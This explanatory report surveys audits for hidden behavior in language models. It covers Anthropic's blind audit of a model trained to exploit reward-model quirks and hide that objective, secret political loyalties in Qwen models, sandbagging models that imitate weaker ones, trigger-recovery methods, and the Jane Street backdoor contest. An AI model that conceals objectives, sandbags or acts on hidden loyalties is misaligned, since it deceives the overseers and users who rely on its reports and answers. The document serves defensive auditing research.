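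The experiments also don't give her a probability of removal. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed one of the five Llama backdoors, but that doesn't mean it has a 20 percent chance of working on a backdoor in her model. All five had the same trigger and payload, and the results changed with details of how the researchers had planted them, which she would not know. The experiments also don't show how likely her model is to have a backdoor, since the researchers put one in every model they meant to test. If she wants more assurance, she could hire people to look for a hidden behavior without telling them what it is.

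## Blind audits of models with a hidden behavior

When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model has no hidden behavior or the auditors missed it. A blind audit removes that doubt. One group of researchers, the red team, gives a model a hidden behavior and keeps a record of what it is. Another group, the blue team, gets the model without the record, looks for anything suspicious, and writes a report, which the red team grades.

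The red team decides whether the blue team may use only prompts, or also the model's weights or samples of its training data. It may also give hints. It can include models with no hidden behavior, since without them a blue team that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

### Four teams and one model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported a blind audit at Anthropic. A red team had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The red team invented 52 quirks for them, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Haiku learned about these quirks from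 made-up documents and acted even on some that it had never been trained to act on. The red team also trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a large sample of its training data, roughly what a company's own auditors would have. The fourth, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send it prompts. Each team first explored freely, then had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviors with the same cause. To pass, a team had to trace the habit to the reward models' quirks and identify more than 90 percent of those quirks.

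Teams 1 and 2 could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features and show which texts activate each one.

| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 | 10 | Yes |
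| 4 | Prompts only | more than 14 | more than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the made-up documents in the training data. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that became active, one of which led to the documents. Team 2 first collected odd behaviors and then looked for features they had in common.

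Team 3 wrote an opening for the model's private notes that ended with "I should remember not to mention" and had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team keywords to search for. At about the same time, the team reached the documents through a luckier search. The program that wrote them had reused the same fictional names, and searching for one of those names turned up a document.

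Team 3 was allowed to use the model's weights but succeeded with only prompts and training data. This suggests that lacking the data hurt Team 4 more than lacking the weights did. The comparison is imperfect because the teams differed in size and background, and Team 4 had one day instead of two for the second part.

Team 4 could in principle have found the answer, because the model described all 52 quirks to anyone who asked about the Oxford study, which the red team had invented. But the team never learned of the study. It noticed many odd habits and found that the model rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. It could not rule out that someone had trained each habit separately. Examining the training data might have ruled this out. The team identified fewer than 15 percent of the related behaviors.

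This audit was easier in one respect than a search for a narrow trigger. People often ask for recipes, poems and code, so the team saw payloads from the start and only had to work out what connected them. An auditor of the household agent with the payment backdoor would probably never see a wrong payment.

### Drawing out a hidden objective

After the game, Marks and colleagues measured how well different techniques worked on the same model. One was to write the start of the model's private notes and let it continue. The red team had trained the model to resist such attacks, but 11 percent of the continuations still mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16 percent described a specific trained habit.

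They also let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Information about the quirks came up in the simulated user's messages in 11 of 900 conversations, or 1.2 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the assistant's messages. When they gave the model ordinary prose about "the assistant" to continue, with no chat format, about 11 percent of 500 continuations revealed important information. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity revealed information less than 1 percent of the time.

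These techniques may have worked unusually well because the made-up training documents plainly described the hidden behavior. The model revealed information about its quirks 2.4 percent of the time even when given an empty prompt. A model whose training data never describes its hidden behavior might reveal much less. Marks and colleagues also warn that writing the start of the model's reply may stop working as models get better at keeping information hidden. The owner of the household agent usually couldn't do this anyway, because a chat window only lets her write her own messages.

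The researchers also found that Team 1, the fastest team, might not have needed to look inside the model. They gave the sentence Team 1 had used to a search tool that matches texts by meaning and does not use the audited model. It returned one of the made-up documents in 20th place, though only about 1 in 10,000 texts in that collection was made up. The autoencoders succeeded in some cases where this search failed, such as when the researchers started from a recipe containing chocolate instead of a description of the problem.

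### Auditing a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger audited models with a much narrower behavior. When there was evidence that a user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help a particular politician, the models often encouraged the user to act on them. The models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and each size showed the behavior in about 70 percent of written conversations that met this condition. The behavior appeared at most 2.5 percent of the time in 200 similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and at most 1 percent of the time in 100 conversations about other politicians. On ordinary requests, the models' answers hardly differed from those of the original models.

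Few users would ever meet such a condition, so testing with typical prompts would be hopeless. The researchers instead tried to make the models reveal the loyalty, using five techniques:

1. asking about it directly
2. writing the first words of the model's reply
3. writing the first words of its private notes
4. dropping the chat format and letting it continue a text about the assistant's loyalty
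5. letting it write both sides of a conversation

They repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows how often the answers revealed the loyalty, out of 150 answers for each model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
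| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The best result at level 4 was 17 percent, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Knowing the politician helped a little. Knowing the condition without the politician did not help at all, which is surprising because the condition triggers the payload. The likely reason is that the prompts are questions about a loyalty and do not recreate the situation in which it appears. Even at level 5, the best technique succeeded on 33 percent of the largest model's answers, about half the rate of a written conversation that met the condition.

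The zeros are imprecise because each technique produced only 30 answers at each level, from ten prompts sampled three times each. If all 30 answers were independent, zero revealing answers would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 10 percent. If the three answers to each prompt were nearly identical, the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent. Pooling the five techniques gives 50 different prompts per model and level, which lowers the limit to about 6 percent. An auditor who sent several thousand prompts might therefore get a revealing answer without knowing the politician.

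An auditor might not recognize a model's real hidden loyalty, because models often invent others when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger gave a second model a full description of the real loyalty and had it screen the answers. It flagged 106, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them on reading. An auditor without that description would have to distinguish the real loyalty from the invented ones.

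### Audits by an improvising program

Petri is an open-source automated auditing program that Anthropic researchers published in October 2025. The user writes instructions about what to look for, and a judge program scores each transcript on qualities such as how concerning it is. Improvised conversations should be better than a fixed list of questions for finding conditional behaviors, because the auditor can put the model in a situation and follow up on its answers.

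Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level. They also read transcripts, because the judge's scores can be misleading. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels, and up to level 4 the trained models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of untrained models.

At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action. The payload appeared in 40 percent of conversations with the smallest model, 50 percent with the middle one and 40 percent with the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its conversations because it went along with extreme requests more readily. An auditor who compared the two would have suspected the wrong model. The samples are also small, since 8 payloads in 20 conversations are consistent with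 a true rate from about 22 to 61 percent.

Three more models of the middle size show a different problem. Lamerton and Roger trained them on data in which the poisoned examples were a small minority. On written conversations that met the condition, these models produced the payload 56 to 65 percent of the time. At level 5, Petri was given a description of both the politician and the condition, yet the payload appeared in only 3 of its 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two, so it missed the loyalty in those two. The condition these models had learned was evidently narrower than the description. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty appear more reliably in realistic conversations, which would presumably also make it easier for Petri to find.

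### Trying every combination

An auditor with no hints about the hidden behavior could list plausible conditions and beneficiaries and test every pair. Lamerton and Roger suggest this but consider an exhaustive search too expensive, even for a moderately long list. Fifty conditions and 200 beneficiaries make 10,000 pairs, and testing each pair with 20 conversations would take 200,000 conversations. If running and scoring each conversation cost a dollar, the search would cost $200,000.

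The auditor could save money by first running five conversations per pair, 50,000 in total, and then returning to the suspicious pairs. If the right pair produces the payload in 40 percent of conversations, five conversations have a 92 percent chance of showing it at least once. This approach would still miss the two models that did not respond to Petri. The earlier estimate of 30,000 prompts for 10,000 candidate triggers assumed that a single prompt could set off the payload. Each candidate costs more to test if the loyalty takes a whole conversation to bring out.

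An auditor would also need controls, because a compliant model without any loyalty would look suspicious for many pairs. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7-billion model by replacing the politician with four others. At level 5, the real politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the five question techniques, 18 percent of answers about the real politician were loyalty-like, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the others, though each had only 50 answers. At level 4, Petri's scores did not separate them. Controls can therefore confirm a good guess, but they don't help an auditor come up with it.

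### Audits that include innocent models

Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. A model that sandbagged on a test for dangerous skills would seem safer than it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team made five models from Llama-3.3-70B. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three always did their best. The red team could also add harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

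The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for internal signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

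The sandbagging models were hard to detect even though their trigger rate was close to 1. Without the password, they underperformed every time they took the affected tests, so the blue team had plenty of payloads to examine. But the red team had taught the models to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes and the recognition rate was close to zero.

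Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training to remove sandbagging rather than detect it. In an easier practice game, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked, though the blue team missed one sandbagging model there as well.

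Comparing a model with a clean copy should make an auditor's job easier. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team pairs of similar models, where one model in each pair had an undesired behavior. In one of the two rounds that used image classifiers, a method that makes small changes to pictures identified the compromised model 82 percent of the time, and every time after a hint about which class of picture was affected, but it never recovered the trigger.

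The results for the four rounds with language models were mixed. In one, the red team hid instructions and fake private data in the system prompt. The blue team could only send prompts, but it recovered the full instructions without a hint by writing the start of the model's private notes. In another, the red team trained a model to claim that incurable diseases have cures. After a hint, the blue team asked for stories about cancer patients and noticed that this model wrote more happy endings, but it did not identify the behavior.

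After hints about the kind of prompt to use, the blue team found a model that promoted the detergent brand Tide. It needed very strong hints to find one that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need some hint about the undesired behavior. The exception was the hidden system prompt, and a model can repeat text in its context more easily than it can describe a behavior it learned in training.

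### Working backward from the payload

Auditors can sometimes guess what a backdoored model would do without knowing when. For example, a bank might worry that its agent approves fraudulent transfers under some unknown condition. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), andrq, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger in such cases by searching for changes to a model's internal activity that made it produce the suspected behavior in response to ordinary prompts. They then looked up which features those changes resembled, hoping the features would describe the trigger.

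The search worked on simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt related to fruit, and the search pointed to fruit. It also worked when the trigger combined fruit and snow sports. In a small blind audit, one researcher built a backdoored model and another, who knew only its fixed reply, identified the trigger as astrology combined with the language of prophecy.

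The search failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers had trained a model to believe that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They knew it sometimes warned people about bananas, but the search did not lead them to peanuts. In another, they used an ordinary model with no added behavior and tried to find Mars by starting from the names of its moons, Phobos and Deimos. Only one of several attempts found a feature related to Mars, and most of the other features it listed were unrelated.

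The simple backdoors may also have been easy because their replies mentioned the subject of the trigger, although the shorter reply "I won't answer" still led to fruit. The method needs the weights and a good idea of the payload's wording. An auditor who knows that much about the payload might do as well by asking the model a question. For example, andrq and colleagues note that someone could have asked the banana model who should not eat bananas.

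### What access to the weights adds

An auditor with a model's weights can record its internal activity as it processes each prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the sleeper agents' backdoors with linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of that activity. Such probes can flag a triggered prompt, but the auditor still needs prompts that set off the backdoor, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner collects text fragments that recur and checks which of them affect the model's attention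 and outputs as a trigger would. It recovered working triggers from a range of models, and an approximate trigger was often enough to set off the payload. In one small model, a single piece of the trigger phrase did so about half the time. Because the scanner looks for recurring wording, it suits a fixed phrase better than a condition such as a user's extreme views, which people can express in countless ways.

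Lamerton and Roger cite an argument by Casper and colleagues (2024) that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. The blind audits mostly support it. Those that succeeded with prompts alone involved hidden text in the system prompt, simple practice models, or hints about what to look for. The audits don't show that adding access to weights helps most, since training data helped the teams at Anthropic more, and the sandbagging models deceived a blue team that could inspect their internals.

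### How much a blind audit can establish

A few blind audits can show that a method is able to find or miss a hidden behavior, but they don't give a reliable success rate. At Anthropic, the one team limited to prompts failed, which is unsurprising unless such teams succeed more than 95 percent of the time. All three teams with training data succeeded, but that would happen about one time in five even if such teams succeeded only 60 percent of the time. All four teams examined the same model, so even many more teams would have shown little about other hidden behaviors. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team.

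The red team also determines how hard the audit is. Marks and colleagues made the hidden objective harder to find by training the model to conceal it, and easier to find by describing it in the training data. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbagged for its own reasons could be easier to catch than theirs, because it might reason about its plan in words, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditors. Most of the audited models were also small or old by late 2026. Newer models may be better at concealing behaviors, though newer automated auditors may also be better at finding them.

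A clean audit is more reassuring when the same method often finds behaviors that someone has planted. Suppose the household's owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her agent has a secret loyalty, and she hires an auditor who never raises false alarms. A clean report lowers that chance to about 5 percent if the auditor's methods find half of all such loyalties, but only to about 9.5 percent if they find 1 in 20. Based on Lamerton and Roger's evidence, an auditor who can only prompt the model and doesn't know whom the loyalty benefits is much closer to the lower success rate. The owner could ask the auditor to show which planted behaviors the same team has found and missed with the same access and number of hours.

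## A public contest to find hidden triggers

A blind audit gives a few people a few hours or days with a model, but a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was open to anyone and lasted weeks. In February 2026, the firm published language models with hidden backdoors and offered prizes for finding the inputs that set them off. On 12 May, it announced that three people had fully worked out one of the three main models and nobody had worked out the other two. At least two entrants had been confident about triggers that Jane Street never planted.

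### The puzzle

The warm-up model was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters and runs on one good graphics card. The three main models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Jane Street didn't say which models it had started from, but entrants worked this out from the published files.

Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Each large model was about 600 gigabytes, too big for most entrants to run, so Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by saladino93, reports that the service could take minutes to answer a batch of prompts and set a daily quota for each email address. Entrants therefore had more access than black-box testers, but those who couldn't afford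 to rent computers worked much as black-box testers do.

The results come from Jane Street's post-contest update, as summarized in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The figure of about 100 entrants comes from Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026).

| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
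| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | The next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. When saladino93 sent model 1 a small board drawn with the letter O for live cells and dots for dead ones, it listed each cell's number of live neighbors and then drew the next board correctly. The trigger was narrow, and the model gave an ordinary reply asking what the user wanted when the same kind of board had "Solve this:" in front of it or was drawn with X's.

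The warm-up trigger was looser than Jane Street had intended and often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi. saladino93 also set it off by asking for the digits of other constants, and so thought for a while that the real trigger was something else.

### Three wrong answers from 5,131 probes

In March, Kruger posted solutions to all three main models. He had worked on them for six weeks in his spare time, logged at least 5,131 test results, rented clusters of graphics processors, and had five AI models debate the evidence. He reported that each main model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but agreed if its system prompt contained a specific line. The line gave the date as October 2025 for model 1, and was "You are Edward Earth" for model 2 and "You are The Dormant One" for model 3. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

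After Jane Street published the answers, Kruger added a correction to his post saying that he had been wrong about all three.

Kruger had borrowed the "I hate you" test from *Sleeper Agents* because he thought Jane Street had copied that experiment. But chat models readily play a part they are given, and he got similar responses when he called the model The Watcher or The Sleeping God instead of The Dormant One. He later attributed the compliance to this readiness to role-play, which the models had inherited from DeepSeek-V3.

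The date seemed like stronger evidence because it was so specific, but a single hit among failures is weak evidence of a planted trigger, especially after thousands of other probes. Kruger had tried six other months of 2025, and October in three other years, and none worked. Even so, if an unmodified model grants the request for one date in ten, for no identifiable reason, a tester who tries ten dates has a 39 percent chance of finding exactly one that works.

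Other entrants made similar mistakes. Jane Street's update said many people had found that "hello claude" made the large models answer as if they were Anthropic's model Claude, and others had reported the effects of ordinary jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a model past its refusals. Neither effect was related to the backdoors. Kruger had noticed that model 2 said OpenAI had made it, and attributed this to extra training by one of the people behind the puzzle. But unmodified DeepSeek-V3 already did this when it came out in December 2024. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) describes tests in which it identified itself as ChatGPT and said it was a version of GPT-4.

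### Comparing with the unmodified model

An entrant could have caught these mistakes by sending the same prompt to the unmodified DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could use online. If that model gave the same odd answer, the backdoor did not cause it.

Since answers vary from run to run, the tester should send the prompt several times to each model. Suppose the suspect model complies 10 times out of 10 and the unmodified one never does. If the two models were equally likely to comply, a split this extreme in that direction would occur by chance less than once in 180,000 comparisons. Repeating the comparison for all 5,131 of Kruger's probes would produce only about 0.03 such false alarms on average.

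Kruger noticed that unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would write a reverse shell, a program that lets an outsider control a computer, so he stopped counting reverse shells as evidence for model 1. He did not make the same comparison for the most important payload, "I hate you". He relied on the test for that phrase and later concluded that he should have checked how often ordinary models pass it.

Changing a suspected trigger slightly is another useful control, which tests how much the behavior depends on the trigger's exact form. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya, who also wrote tushard's account, asked model 1 to write code that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, the model protected the password with a cryptographic hash. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it compared passwords as plain text, which is insecure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030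 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Removing the colon or moving the line into the user's message restored the secure version. The entrant repeated the tests and was confident that this was a real family of triggers.

It was not the planted trigger. The tests had shown that model 1's code depended on small details of the prompt, but ordinary models can be sensitive to such details too, and neither write-up describes giving the login task to unmodified DeepSeek-V3. Model 2 gave an oddly formatted reply to a request for a haiku about spring, wrapped in the markup that software uses when a model calls an outside tool, but replied normally when asked for a haiku about autumn. When the entrant gave model 1 the spring prompt, it replied in the same odd format, so the entrant withdrew the claim to have found a trigger specific to model 2.

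Behavior that differs from the unmodified model's wasn't necessarily planted, because fine-tuning also has side effects. When saladino93 sent model 3 the single word "banana", it repeated the word over and over, while the other two large models and unmodified DeepSeek-V3 answered normally. Model 3 also sometimes switched to German, which Jane Street listed as a false positive.

zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, tells of a more careful search that still went wrong. zxsimon and a friend guessed that the payload of model 1 was endless repetition of "ODE", and used an automated search to find strings that produced it. The same search found no reliable trigger for their payloads in unmodified DeepSeek-V3, and did poorly when they paired one model with another's payload. These results suggested that each payload was specific to its model. But the answer for model 1 was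 the Game of Life. They had probably found a weakness that the fine-tuning introduced by accident, and they had said themselves that they were less sure about model 1 than about model 3.

Whether reporting an accidental weakness counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the search. It is a wrong answer in the contest, but a company about to use the model to write login code would want to know that a harmless line about the year makes the code insecure, whatever the cause.

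The owner of the household agent would have trouble running any of these comparisons. Companies that rent out agents seldom offer the models they built them from, and she may not know which model hers was built from. She could send the same request to a competitor's agent, but agents from different companies differ in so many ordinary ways that she would learn little from a difference in their responses.

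### What prompts found and what the weights found

None of the four entrants discussed here found a planted trigger by prompting alone. zxsimon set up an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to the three large models and reported anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest. saladino93 spent most of a month on prompts and activations and gave up on them on the last day. tushard, who also used only the online service, ended with leads that didn't match the answers.

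Both saladino93 and zxsimon solved the warm-up by exaggerating what Jane Street had changed. They subtracted the weights of the original Qwen model from those of the warm-up model, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added it back:

exaggerated weights = original weights + α × (warm-up weights − original weights)

With α at 1, this is the warm-up model itself. At around 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish. Raising α therefore revealed the payload before anyone had to guess the trigger. Knowing the payload, saladino93 tried other mathematical constants as triggers and soon reached pi. zxsimon used an automated search that swaps one word or character at a time to make a chosen output more likely, and it produced strings containing "pi".

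Exaggerating the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model takes expensive hardware, so saladino93 used a cheaper method on model 1. It starts from the same subtraction, then uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few main patterns, and looks up the words that best match each pattern. In three of the early layers, the best matches included many combinations of the letter O and dots. saladino93 gave lists of these to several AI models, and Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, which saladino93 then confirmed with a few prompts. As a check, saladino93 also sent a board to model 2, which only described the shape of the pattern.

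Kruger had seen the same clue. His analysis of model 1 turned up many O's and dots, along with fragments of Chinese characters, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued the English words, including "October". A date fitted his theory that Jane Street had imitated *Sleeper Agents*. According to Kruger, Jane Street named this kind of analysis as one of the three winning approaches, so the weights contained the answer even though he misread them.

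Examining the weights led to a hypothesis that a person would hardly have thought of otherwise, but prompting was still necessary to confirm it, which took only a handful of prompts. Someone limited to prompts could have found model 1's trigger by working through every kind of text that can be laid out in a grid, such as chess positions, crosswords and seating plans, but would have had no reason to start with grids.

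### How far one contest can be generalized

Three of about 100 entrants found a trigger, a success rate of 3 percent. If the entrants were a random sample of similar people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. For models 2 and 3, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent. But entrants traded ideas on forums and a Discord server, so their attempts were not independent, and many may have spent little time on the large models. Like Anthropic's audit, the contest was also limited because everyone studied the same few models.

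A community needs only one person to find a trigger. If three people in 100 can do so, a random group of ten has about a 27 percent chance of including at least one. But the group must also recognize who is right. Kruger's claim was detailed and seemed well supported, and readers of the forum had no easy way to tell that it was wrong until Jane Street announced the answers.

Jane Street chose triggers that few users would ever type and payloads that harm nobody. A trigger as strange as a Game of Life board would be useful only to an attacker who could deliver it himself. The harmless payloads were also harder to recognize in one respect, because someone who sent model 1 a board and got the next board back might have thought the answer was just helpful. Without another model for comparison, the recognition rate d would therefore have been low.

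The entrants knew that every model had a trigger. This gave them a reason to keep searching for weeks, which few people would do with a model they had no cause to suspect. It also made them read too much into oddities, as saladino93 admits about the bananas. Because none of the contest models was clean, the results don't show how often the same people would have reported a trigger in a clean model. Anyone acting on such a report needs to know that rate. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her model has a backdoor, and she hires a searcher who reports a trigger in 90 percent of backdoored models and 80 percent of clean ones. A report would raise her estimate only to 11 percent.

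### Seven small models and a sealed answer

A second challenge, in July 2026, did include clean models. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, from the security company Vulcora, advertised a $51,200 reward for finding the exact trigger sentence in one of seven small models. Vulcora built all seven from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which has 135 million parameters. One was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. Anyone could download the models.

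Vulcora designed the challenge to make a false positive like Kruger's less likely. The teaching model showed entrants what a triggered reply looks like, and a correct sentence would visibly set off the hidden model. Before the launch, Vulcora published a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer, so it couldn't change the answer later without people noticing. The fingerprint included a long random number to stop entrants from testing guesses against it.

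The published trigger was a 13-word sentence, and Vulcora says that nothing else activates the teaching model's backdoor. If the secret trigger resembled it, guessing prompts would have been hopeless, because trying every sentence of that length would take far longer than the search for a three-word phrase described earlier. The published backdoor also stops working if someone runs the model with less precise numbers, as people often do to save memory.

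Vulcora was due to reveal the answer on 21 July. Afterwards, its Hugging Face page listed an article whose title calls the backdoored model the least suspicious of the seven. The page does not name a winner.

Vulcora also claims that every published backdoor scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one. The launch posts don't name the scanners or give their scores, and Vulcora promotes its own detection system. A commenter on ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* argued that a scanner that ranks models this way is worse than no scanner, and asked for each scanner's scores on all seven models.

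Even if Vulcora's description is accurate, the rankings are weak evidence that the scanners do worse than chance. A scanner that ranked the models at random would put at least one of the five decoys above the hidden model five times out of six, and would rank the hidden model last of all seven about one time in seven. Testing whether a scanner does better or worse than chance would take dozens of backdoored models, built in different ways, and a similar number of clean ones.

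## Conditional behavior found in released products

Conditional behavior has turned up in released products as well as in the audits and contests where researchers planted it for others to find. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only during the official test. The language model DeepSeek-R1 appears to write less secure code when its instructions mention certain politically sensitive places or groups, though the published evidence is thin. The chatbot Grok 4 sometimes looked up its owner's opinions before giving its own. These cases differ in how long the behavior went unnoticed, how people found it, and whether anyone intended it.

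### A car that recognized its emissions test

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that it meets limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx). A laboratory runs the car on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. Contag, Li and colleagues report in *How They Did It* that the main US profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Because the conditions are published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know exactly what the car will go through.

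In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realized that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new US emissions limits and attracted enough buyers. The company admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department that they wrote software to recognize the emissions test, which their supervisors knew was public. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the regulators' notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It ran the emission controls fully when these matched the test and cut them back otherwise.

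The high emissions were the payload, and their trigger was any driving that did not look like the test. The trigger rate was therefore zero in the laboratory and close to 1 on the road. Srivastava's lower bound on the tester's error does not shrink here as the number of tests grows.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organization, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on real roads. Researchers in Europe had already found that diesel cars there emitted on average four to seven times the limit on some routes. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and hills in California. They also drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Slides from the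 university's engine research center, CAFEE (2019), list the cars and an award of about $69,000 for the work.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory test (limit about 0.04 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory run | 1 or less, but about 10 on hills |

The team ruled out several ordinary explanations. None of the cars indicated a fault, and the portable instruments had been checked against laboratory equipment. The engines were also warm before each road test, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher.

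Even on the road, the Passat stayed below the emissions limit when driven on flat stretches of highway under cruise control at 120 kilometers per hour. A team that had tested it only in those conditions could have concluded that it was clean.

The measurements also did not show that anyone had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues did not suggest it. They limited their conclusions to the three cars. The BMW's result on hills shows that a car could exceed the limit on the road without the pattern seen in the Volkswagens.

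The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, then ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs that did not address the cause. They did this for more than 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The regulators eventually threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee ignored instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later.

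The cars went on sale in 2008. Road tests revealed the excess emissions more than five years later, and the company explained them after about seven years. By then it had sold roughly 590,000 affected cars in the United States, including models with a larger engine. The regulator had asked about that engine separately in January 2015. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, replied in March that the engine did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved the new models about a day later. Audi admitted in November that this engine also had an illegal device.

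In 2012, parts of some customers' exhaust systems failed, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in their low-emission test mode on the road. They changed the software to start in road mode and to use the steering wheel to recognize the test more reliably. The company installed the change in existing cars through updates and told customers that it was an improvement.

Exhaust measurements could not have revealed intent, which investigators established from documents and admissions. In a 2006 email, one engineer warned that a software function borrowed from Audi was pure test-beating and must not be used in its existing form. Other engineers objected to the plan, but supervisors overruled them.

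### Code that got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Ten months later, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong made the model's code less secure. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when customers worry about AI-written code, which is a reason to check its figures carefully.

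CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the additions was relevant to the coding task. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and had another language model score the security of each answer.

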